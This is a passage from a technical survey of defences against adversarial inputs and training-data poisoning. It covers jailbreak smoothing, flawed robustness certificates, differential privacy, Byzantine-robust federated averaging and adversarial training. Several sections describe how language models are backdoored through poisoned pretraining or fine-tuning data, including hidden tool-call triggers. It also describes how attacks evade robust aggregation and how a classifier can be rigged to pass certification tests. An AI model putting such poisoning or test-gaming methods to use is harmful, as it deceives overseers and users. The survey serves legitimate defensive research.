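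SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, defends chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. It particularly targets jailbreaks that end in an optimised string of characters. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the results. Its guarantee assumes that the attack fails once a certain number of characters in the string have changed. That is plausible for a fragile string of symbols, but not for a persuasive request in ordinary English, which stays readable despite a few typos. None of these certificates covers an attacker who rewrites the whole text in other words.

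### Rounding errors

The smoothing proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Voráček and Hein (2022) show in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this rounding can produce false certificates. In exact arithmetic, any noisy pixel value could have come from any original value, but when a computer adds the noise, the last digits of the rounded result can reveal the original.

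Their simplest example is a classifier for a single number. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and returns 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. On a computer, it returns 1 for practically every noisy copy of 210/255 but only about 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, yet the prediction changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

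Voráček and Hein then built a classifier for which the procedure certifies a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Ten years earlier, in 2012, Mironov had shown the same problem in differential privacy, where the lowest bits of the added noise can reveal the private value.

Voráček and Hein designed these classifiers to fail. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the standard one. But smoothing's guarantee is supposed to hold for any classifier, including one from a dishonest supplier. A company that knew an inspector's test images could combine a normal classifier with one that earns false certificates on exactly those images, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests. The corrected procedure prevents this with almost no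 extra computation for ordinary images, whose pixels take only 256 values.

Even in exact arithmetic, the certificate is valid only if the classifier treats each noisy copy independently. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A certifier that samples 100,000 copies would get 0 every time and certify that answer with great confidence.

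## Privacy, robust statistics and poisoned training data

Randomized smoothing adapts differential privacy to protect a model from altered inputs. Differentially private training can also protect a model from altered training data, without any adaptation, because it limits how much any one record can change the model and therefore how much one poisoned record can harm it. The attackers in *Truth Serum* poisoned training data to expose other people's records, but most poisoners want to change how the model behaves.

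### How the protection fades

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection this gives. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training method, but not which random noise training will draw, and may change, add or delete up to k records. A cost C measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. Because the noise is random, the attacker can only try to lower the average cost, J. If C is never negative and training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then

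J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

where D is the clean dataset and D̃ the poisoned one. The proof changes one record at a time. As with PixelDP's average scores, each change can lower the average cost by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes can lower it by a factor of at most e^(kε). This is group privacy, the same rule that weakens the guarantee for a secret that occurs several times.

At ε = 0.5 per record, two poisoned records allow a factor of e, and twenty allow e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the attacker wants a certain mistake that training on clean data would produce once in 1,000 runs:

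| Poisoned records | Factor | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 10 | 148 | 15% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The last figure comes from applying the bound to the attacker's failures, which can become at most 22,000 times rarer. DP-SGD has a δ greater than zero, which weakens the guarantee further. At δ = 10⁻⁵, once the attacker has poisoned 23 records, Ma and colleagues' formula no longer rules out an attack that always works.

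The unit of privacy matters here too. If the guarantee covers everything one user contributes, then k is the number of malicious users, and a user with a thousand poisoned sentences gains at most a factor of e^ε. But an attacker can get around this limit by creating fake accounts (Sybils).

Ma and colleagues also attacked two simple kinds of private model. Their attacks worked better with more poisoned records and with a larger ε, but did much less damage than the bound allows. Either better attacks exist, or private training resists poisoning better than its guarantee implies.

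### Clipping, noise and the guarantee

In DP-SGD, either the clipping or the noise might weaken a poisoning attack, regardless of the privacy guarantee. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) varied clipping and noise separately in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, so clipping should affect them more.

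In one test, an attacker added poisoned shopping records with plausible labels to make a logistic regression model misclassify a chosen customer. With a single poisoned record, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9%. A looser clipping limit plus noise of only 1% of that limit worked equally well, although so little noise gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

Clipping alone did not stop attackers who could add several records. They still succeeded more than 94% of the time, and the average number of records they needed rose only from 1.1 to 5.4. Each clipped gradient is short, but several that point in the same direction add up. Adding much more noise cut the success rate to 7%, but the model also lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

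Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, tested DP-SGD on a language model with three billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training reviews and gave them all the same label. The table shows how often "cf" then produced that label in new reviews:

| Poisoned reviews | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
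|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy on normal reviews fell from about 96% to 94% at ε = 8 and to between 88% and 90% at ε = 1.

This pattern matches only the general shape of the group-privacy bound, which Waheed and colleagues say it follows. For 67 records, the bound allows a factor of e^67 at ε = 1 and e^536 at ε = 8, both too large to rule anything out. If the guarantee explained the protection, ε = 1 should also work far better than ε = 8, but the results were similar. Clipping may explain much of the effect, though the study did not test it alone.

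A simpler defence, ONION, deletes words that a language model flags as out of place. It removed the trigger "cf" from every triggered review and kept the attack's success rate at about 8% or less, however many reviews the attacker had poisoned. An attacker who used an ordinary phrase as the trigger might get past it.

Other experiments with DP-SGD were less encouraging. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) found that more noise lowered both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on small photographs. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) reports that in federated learning the noise weakens backdoors but may also hide the statistical traces that other defences rely on.

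### From robust estimators to private ones

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. A single wrong record can move a mean by any amount, but a median stays within the range of the correct values as long as fewer than half the records are wrong. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei connected this field with privacy in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009). In their method, the analyst proposes a limit on how far one record could move the estimate, then runs a noisy test of whether many records would have to change before the limit failed. If the test passes, the analyst releases the estimate with added noise, and otherwise releases nothing. The method starts from an estimator that is already robust, such as the median or the interquartile range, a measure of spread that tolerates corruption of just under a quarter of the data.

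*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) describes a more general conversion. The algorithm scores each possible answer by roughly the number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score).

For the ages 31, 40, 44, 52 and 60, the median, 44, scores 0. Any other age from 40 to 52 scores 1, the remaining ages from 31 to 60 score 2, and everything else scores 3. If one person's age changes, no score changes by more than 1. Each answer's weight and the total weight therefore each change by a factor of at most e^ε, so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

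The scores make the answer private, and it is accurate because the estimator is robust. In a large dataset, changing a few records usually moves the median only slightly, so all the answers with low scores are close to the true one. With a mean, changing one record could produce any answer, so every answer would score 0 or 1 and the random choice would be useless.

Answers far from the truth each have little weight, but there may be infinitely many of them, so one version of the algorithm excludes answers with high scores. If the robust estimator tolerates corruption of a fraction η of the data, the cutoff is 0.9η times the number of records. With 10,000 records and η = 10%, the algorithm excludes answers that score more than 900. It also refuses to answer if the lowest score is 700 or more, and always answers if the lowest score is below 300. Between these limits, the probability of refusing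 rises gradually, so that one record has little effect on it.

Privacy can also imply robustness, but only for a very reliable estimator. If a private estimator is badly wrong with probability β on clean data, then with k poisoned records it is badly wrong with probability at most e^(kε)·β, ignoring δ. To tolerate corruption of 1% of 10,000 records at ε = 0.5, the estimator would need a β far below e^(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Some simple statistics can be estimated this reliably, but nobody has proved anything similar for a neural network's predictions. Also, nobody has a robust estimator of a neural network's parameters to convert into a private one.

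### Splitting the data and voting

PATE, another private training method, trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, and a "student" model then learns from their noisy votes. Razmi and colleagues found that it resisted backdoors, and attribute this to the separate training. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use separate training and voting without any noise:

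1. Assign each training example to one of many parts, using a hash function of the example's own content.
2. Train a model on each part, with every random choice fixed in advance.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes, and settle ties by a fixed rule.

Because the hash depends only on a record's content, inserting or deleting one record changes only one part. One poisoned record can therefore change at most one vote.

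If 100 models vote 70 to 30, an attacker who adds 19 records can at most narrow the vote to 51 to 49, which leaves the prediction unchanged. A twentieth record could produce a tie, which the original class wins only if the tie-breaking rule favours it. Altering an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so it can affect two models. Nine altered records therefore cannot change the prediction, but a tenth could also produce a tie.

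This certificate applies to a single prediction by a particular trained ensemble, and it holds even if one poisoned record gives the attacker complete control of a model in that ensemble. DP-SGD's guarantee is about the probability of an outcome over all possible training runs, so to certify a prediction with it, the defender has to train many models and estimate how often they agree.

Splitting the data makes each model less accurate. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. Certifying an image against 500 insertions takes at least 1,000 models, each trained on about 60 images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder to learn, they certified half of the test images against only nine insertions.

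*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting among models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible.

The certificate also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines voting with randomized smoothing to defend against attackers who alter both the training data and the input. It treats picking one of N models at random as a differentially private algorithm with ε = 0 and δ = R/N, because R changed records can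 affect at most R of the models.

Suppose there are two classes, 100 models and noise of σ = 0.5 on each image, and the leading class gets 70% of the votes. The certified radius is 0.26 if the attacker can change only the image, but falls to about 0.15 if the attacker can also change ten records, because the majority must then come from the other 90 models alone.

The same paper corrects an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, which did not account for several poisoned records together shifting a training step more than one record could. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add noise to randomly chosen training examples as well as to the test input. This lets them certify predictions against an attacker who alters many examples, each only slightly, but not against one who publishes whole web pages for a language model's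 developer to collect.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly changed across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 250 documents were enough and 100 generally were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest dataset. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish.

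A robust estimator that tolerates 1% corruption would easily handle 0.00016%. But nearly every training document that contains the trigger may be poisoned, and adding more clean text does not change that. This may be why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data.

Both kinds of certificate also count records, so this finding is consistent with their assumptions, but 250 documents are far too many for either. To survive 250 insertions, an ensemble needs at least 501 models that all agree. If they shared 260 billion tokens equally, each would get about 520 million, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters at Souly and colleagues' ratio of tokens to parameters. Differential privacy also gives too weak a bound. VaultGemma's guarantee is ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the attack's 420,000 tokens fill about 410 sequences, so the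 bound for the whole attack is e^820.

More complicated backdoors seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at around 1,000. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random seed. Adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor and helped to hide it by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger.

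*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoning the pretraining text of a model that would later act as an agent. With 50,000 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 0.8% of prompts after all later training. It worked on 1.4% with 2,500 documents and on 20% when the poison made up 0.1% of the data. Each level was tested in only one training run. All runs used the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. They do show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

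Voting may work much better in practice than its certificates suggest. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an existing attack that poisons the human preferences used to fine-tune a language model, so that the model brings up a chosen subject. When the subject was Donald Trump, an attacker who controlled 10% of the data succeeded 36% of the time against a single model but only 1.5% of the time against 20 models that voted on each token. The certificate can't explain this, since with 20 models it covers at most ten insertions.

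One possible explanation is that splitting the data leaves each of the 20 models with about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may be too few to implant a backdoor. An attacker who knew about the vote could add more poison, or choose examples that the hash function sends to just over half of the models, so that each of those gets enough.

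## Byzantine-robust averaging and proofs about updates

A client in federated learning can poison the model without touching its training data, because it can send the server any numbers it likes. If four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter and a fifth sends 100, the average is 20.8. The fifth client can also choose the result, for example making the average −3 by sending −19. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single Byzantine client can do this with any fixed weighted average.

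### Fault tolerance without copies

Computer scientists have studied Byzantine machines since at least 1982, when Lamport, Shostak and Pease described the problem as one of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan. The classical remedy is replication, in which several machines run the same program on the same input and the honest machines' identical answers outvote the wrong ones.

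Blanchard and colleagues explain why this remedy suits machine learning poorly. If every machine recomputed every update, there would be no point in dividing up the work. If the machines only voted on a proposed update, they could not tell whether it came from real data. A company that controls all the data can give the same examples to several machines and use a code to correct errors in their results, but federated clients keep their data to themselves. Even honest clients send different updates, so a vote cannot identify an exact answer and the server must estimate one.

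### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, which is 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest. With β = 20%, it drops 0.9 and 100 and gives about 1.03. The server must set β to at least the share of Byzantine clients.

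Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. If up to f of the n clients are Byzantine, the server does the following:

1. Measure the distance from each update to every other.
2. For each update, add up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Use the update with the lowest total and discard the rest.

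With f = 1, the score of each of the five updates depends on its two nearest neighbours. The updates of 1.0 each score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the update of 100 scores about 19,600, so the server uses 1.0.

Counting only the nearest neighbours prevents a simple form of collusion. If the server added up the distances to all the other updates, one attacker could send 100 and another 20.8. The second update would then be at the centre of all six, so the server would choose it.

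The proofs for all three rules assume an honest server, a minority of Byzantine clients and honest clients whose data come from the same distribution. Krum needs more than 2f + 2 clients when f of them are Byzantine, and its proof also requires honest updates to be close to one another. With 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, the true gradient must be more than 11 times as long as a typical honest client's deviation from it. This condition is hard to meet late in training, when the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the random deviations may not.

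Yin and colleagues worked out how much accuracy the attackers can cost. Suppose m clients each hold n examples and a fraction α of the clients are Byzantine. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the trimmed mean is

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

With 100 clients, 10% of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples per client, both terms are 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error. No method can do better when the training error is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, but the training error of neural networks rarely has that shape.

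The formula also leaves out the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions about the gradients, rules that treat each parameter separately can have an error √d times the best possible, or 1,000 times for a model with a million parameters.

### Attacks within the honest spread

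Attackers can shift the median without sending outliers. Suppose three honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and two attackers both send 0.8. The median falls to 0.8, while the plain average is 0.92, which is closer to the honest average of 1.0. The server has no grounds for rejecting 0.8, because an honest client sent it too.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this into a general attack. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, the attackers need two honest clients with values above theirs to form a majority. If honest values follow a bell curve, at least two of the 26 honest clients will probably lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The attackers therefore all send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations for every parameter in every round, and this value becomes the median. They can estimate the mean and standard deviation from updates they compute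 honestly themselves, so they don't need to see anyone else's.

Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. If each of the d parameters has variance σ², two honest updates differ by a squared distance of about 2σ²d. Suppose the attackers all submit the same update, one standard deviation from the mean in every parameter. It is about as far from the honest updates as they are from each other, but the attackers' copies are at distance zero from one another, so Krum gives them the lowest score.

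Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients. Bulyan, one of the defenses in the table, runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean. The first column of results shows the relative loss of accuracy when about 20% of clients tried to ruin the model. The second shows how often a planted trigger worked when 24% of clients tried to insert a backdoor.

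| Rule | Accuracy lost | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 81% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84% |
| Krum | 66% | 95% |

Averaging did best because the honest clients diluted the attack. If 20% of the clients shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. But a server can't rely on averaging, since one client that sends 100 would defeat it. In another test, on handwritten digits, a stronger version of the backdoor also worked every time against averaging.

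An averaging rule can keep its result within the range of honest values and still move training in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the honest average.

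### Clients with different data

When clients have different kinds of data, their honest updates vary more, so malicious updates are harder to tell apart from them. Robust averaging rules can then fail even if nobody attacks. If eleven clients send 1 and ten send −1, the average is about 0.05, but the median is 1, the same as it would be without the ten.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this on handwritten digits, with different digits on different clients. In their test without attackers, some digits were also much rarer than others, and models trained with the median or Krum learned little about the rare ones. In a second test, all digits were equally common, but five of the 25 clients were malicious and copied the update of one honest client. No filter can distinguish such a copy from the original, but the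 copies give that client's data far too much weight.

| Rule | No attackers, rare digits | Five copying attackers | Five copying attackers, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

The last column shows bucketing, the repair that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed. The server pairs clients at random, averages each pair's updates and applies the robust rule to the averages. This halves the variance, but one attacker can corrupt a pair's average, so the share of bad inputs may double. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that random pairing makes the updates more alike only on average, and that an unlucky draw can make the result worse. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, before applying the rule.

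Neither repair solves the underlying problem, which is that the server can't always tell whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from the only client with a rare kind of data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this leaves an error that more training does not reduce, and that is proportional to the share of attackers and to the variance between honest clients' gradients.

One exception is a model large enough to fit every client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero together, so an attacker can't disguise a harmful update as normal variation between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such a perfect fit realistic for large neural networks. It seems less plausible for language models, which do not predict all their training text perfectly.

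### Learning from earlier rounds

Small attacks do damage because they push in the same direction every round, while honest noise changes direction. In a companion paper, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any rule that treats each round separately can be left with a permanent error by such an attack. Their remedy is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average m, which it updates in each round by

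m ← (1 − β)g + βm

With β = 0.9, momentum reduces the standard deviation of honest noise to about 23% of its original value, because independent errors partly cancel. A constant shift does not cancel, so one that was one standard deviation from the mean is now more than four away. Attackers can shrink the shift to stay hidden, but then it does less harm. Momentum smooths out only the randomness within each client, not the lasting differences between clients' data. In the tests where clients had different data, it was not enough without bucketing.

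The same paper proposes a rule called centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each client's update x_i can pull away from it:

v + (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

If v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the update of 100 in the opening example counts as 1.5, and the result is 1.1. Unlike the median, the rule still gives weight to honest clients whose updates are far from the rest. In the digit tests, it reached 98.8% accuracy without attackers and 91.5% against the copying attack, even without bucketing. The proof covers at most 10% attackers, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, so it explains little of this success. In 2023, Özfatura and colleagues published an attack designed against centred clipping.

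Momentum also requires the same clients to take part in many rounds. If different clients can be Byzantine in each round, the impossibility result applies to every method, including those that use information from earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which would work for a group of hospitals. But in large phone deployments, most phones take part only once, so they have no running average to send.

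### How many attackers are realistic

Most of these experiments gave the attacker at least a fifth of the clients, and one gave it 11 of 25. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) replied in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker could control only a far smaller share of the clients in a large deployed system. They concluded that simple defences that need little computation are then enough against attacks that aim to ruin the model's overall accuracy.

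An attacker would need about 7 million phones to control a fifth of the 35.5 million available for Google's Japanese keyboard model. If an attacker controlled 0.1% of the phones and the server picked 1,000 at random each round, a typical round would include one malicious phone. If the server also clipped every update to a maximum length C, that phone could move the average by at most C/1,000.

The argument is weaker for small groups, where one corrupt hospital out of ten makes up 10% of the clients. It also assumes that every malicious client requires a real device, so it depends on keeping out Sybils (fake clients controlled by one attacker). It concerns attacks on overall accuracy, while a backdoor may need much less influence.

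*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes laboratory tests of a better-organised attack, in which malicious clients first send their updates to a hidden server. The attacker knows which defence is in use, so the server can simulate it and adjust the updates each round until they would pass. As in Baruch and colleagues' attack, the server uses the updates of the clients it controls to estimate what honest updates look like. Against a defence that tracked each client's history, the attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.6% to 9.2%, about the level of random guessing.

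Shaaban and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier defences partly to an assumption that attackers do not collude, but the proofs for Krum and the trimmed mean explicitly allow collusion. The proofs' assumptions about the honest clients are a likelier weak point. Shaaban and colleagues also propose a defence that compares each update with a prediction from the client's past updates, and report that it restores accuracy to over 90%. An orchestrator that knew about this check could presumably simulate it too.

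### Proving that a hidden update is small

Median, trimmed mean and Krum compare individual updates, which the masking protocol hides from the server. Under secure aggregation, the server in the opening example would learn only that the five updates add up to 104.

One compromise is to apply secure aggregation to small groups and take the median of the groups' averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* suggests combining bucketing with privacy protocols in this way. But if 1,000 clients form 50 groups of 20, an attacker with one client in each of 25 groups controls half of the averages. The server can tolerate at most 24 attackers instead of almost 500, and each client hides in a group of at most 20 instead of 1,000. Trusted hardware could also compute the median of decrypted updates, but clients would have to trust it.

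Clipping is another option, because each client can clip its own update and the server still needs only the sum. A malicious client won't clip its update voluntarily, so the server has to require a zero-knowledge proof that it did. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a client's update is (2, 3) and its length may be at most 5. The client first commits to its numbers, which fixes them without revealing them, and then proves that 2² + 3² is at most 25. To do this, it commits to the five binary digits of the difference, 25 − 13 = 12, or 01100. It proves that the digits represent the right difference and that each digit b is 0 or 1, by showing that b(b − 1) = 0. If the squares added up to 30, the difference would be −5, or 95 modulo 100, which needs seven binary digits, so no valid proof would exist.

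The proof must also limit each entry separately. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, an entry of 50 has a square of 2,500, which reduces to 0, so without this limit a large update could pass as a small one. The client must also prove that the numbers in the commitment are the ones it sends to the aggregation protocol.

Prio (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) checks that a client's data is valid using several servers that each hold a share of it. The client does the multiplications needed for the check and encodes their results in a polynomial, which it also splits into shares. A false polynomial agrees with the correct one at only a few points, so the servers can catch it by testing one random point. This test requires only one joint multiplication by the servers, however many the client did. Prio keeps the data private as long as one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only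 if all of them are.

Two later systems work with the single server typical of federated learning:

- **RoFL**, from Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), adds commitments and proofs to secure aggregation. On a common elliptic curve a commitment takes at least 32 bytes. If each 16-bit entry has its own, a million entries take 32 MB instead of 2 MB, before counting the proofs.
- **EIFFeL**, from Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2022), has clients check one another's updates using secret shares, and it can remove an invalid update from the total. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, it trained a small digit classifier at 2.4 seconds per round. Each client shares its whole update with all the others, however, which increases its upload about a hundredfold.

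For comparison, masking alone less than doubles the upload.

A valid proof shows that an update is within the length limit, but such an update can still be malicious. If 10 of 100 clients send updates of the maximum length in the same direction, they move the average by a tenth of that length in every round, while honest updates partly cancel each other out. The attack by Baruch and colleagues could pass the length check easily because its updates are about as long as honest ones.

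Lycklama and colleagues found that norm bounds stop some, but not all, serious backdoor attacks. A useful model has to learn from rare examples that only a few clients have, and an attacker can disguise a backdoor as one of these. Requiring the client to also prove that it computed its update correctly from some dataset would not help if the client had invented the dataset. Paying participants for honest work might discourage attackers who only want to profit, but not those who want to do harm.

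### A client that both poisons and spies

Researchers usually study clients that send poisoned updates separately from servers that pry into clients' data. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two threats in a "maliciously curious" client, which poisons its updates to reconstruct other clients' data.

The client takes part in two consecutive rounds and subtracts the first global model from the second to get the combined update. It then applies gradient matching to this update, guessing which averaging rule the server used. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because every client receives the new model.

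Poisoning helps the attacker because gradients from a badly trained model tend to reveal more about the training data. When the attacker reversed the sign of its updates, the model's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 81% to 48%, and the attacker's reconstructions were more accurate than those of a client that observed without poisoning.

Defences sometimes helped the attacker for the same reason. Against the listening client, the four robust rules that were tested lowered accuracy on the digits from 82% to 59–75% and made reconstruction easier. A wrongly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10–15%. But when the median blocked the reversed updates on clothing images, reconstruction became harder.

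These experiments had only ten clients, and the reconstructions were rough. The average error on the digits was about 0.29, compared with about 0.31 for a plain grey square if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual. The study shows that a defence can change leakage in either direction, but not that a client could recover recognisable private photographs from a large system.

### Robust rules and privacy noise

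When the clients in the same study used local differential privacy, more noise made reconstruction easier during the first 20 rounds, probably because it slowed training. Later, the strongest noise hindered the attacker. The early result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which limits what the model reveals about any one example but not how closely an attacker's guess may resemble a typical digit.

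Combining noise with robust rules improved privacy in some tests with the median, but Krum with noise leaked more information than no defence when the attacker poisoned its updates. With a backdoor attack on clothing images, Krum with noise also reduced accuracy to 18%.

Krum's assumptions suggest why robust averaging works badly with added noise. Noise makes honest updates less alike, which is what attackers need. In a model with a million parameters and batches of 100 examples, Yue and colleagues' weakest noise would be about 30 times as long as the longest permitted gradient. In the earlier case of 25 clients, Krum's proof requires the gradient to be 11 times as long as the noise. Meeting that condition would take batches about 340 times larger.

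In 2021, Guerraoui and colleagues found that directly combining privacy noise with standard robust rules becomes impractical for large models. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error of any method that protects each client's data from everyone else and also tolerates Byzantine clients, so better algorithms can reduce the loss of accuracy but not eliminate it. They also described a method that nearly reaches this limit.

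The loss is smaller with central or distributed differential privacy, which add less noise to the total. Clipping then limits both how much any client can reveal and how far any client can push the model. A server that can read the individual updates can enforce the clipping itself, but one that can read only their sum needs a proof from every client that its update was clipped.

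## Zero-sum games: adversarial training and the order of moves

The best-organised attackers on federated learning knew which defence the server used and tested their updates against a copy of it before sending them. Game theory offers a way to plan for such attackers. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker therefore wants nothing the defender could safely offer, unlike a participant who responds to payments. The defender can only choose the strategy that does best against the attacker's best reply.

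### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies this idea to every training example. The standard version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker may add a change δ to an image x, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, and the trainer looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

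The loss L measures how wrong the model is about the correct label y, and E is the average over the data. The maximum is the attacker's move and the minimum is the trainer's. Usually S allows every colour value in the image to change by at most ε. Training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift each one by a random amount within the allowed range.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
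3. If a value has left its allowed range, move it back to the edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with a new batch.

The attack in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, α is 2 and a colour value is 100 in the original image, so it may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the attack raises it every round, it goes to 105, 107 and then 108, where it stays. With ten rounds, training needs about eleven gradient computations per image instead of one.

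If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model. But PGD may miss the change that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were similar, which suggests that an attacker using gradients would struggle to find a change with a much higher loss. They compare this limit on the attacker to the limit on computing power that cryptographers assume. The evidence for their limit is much weaker, because it comes from experiments on a few networks. A model trained this way also has no certified radius.

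The method has nevertheless held up well. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Its accuracy is 44% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with later, stronger attacks.

### Robust accuracy today

The best known accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, according to RobustBench. The attacker knows the model and may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained partly on 300 million synthetic images and classifies 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly.

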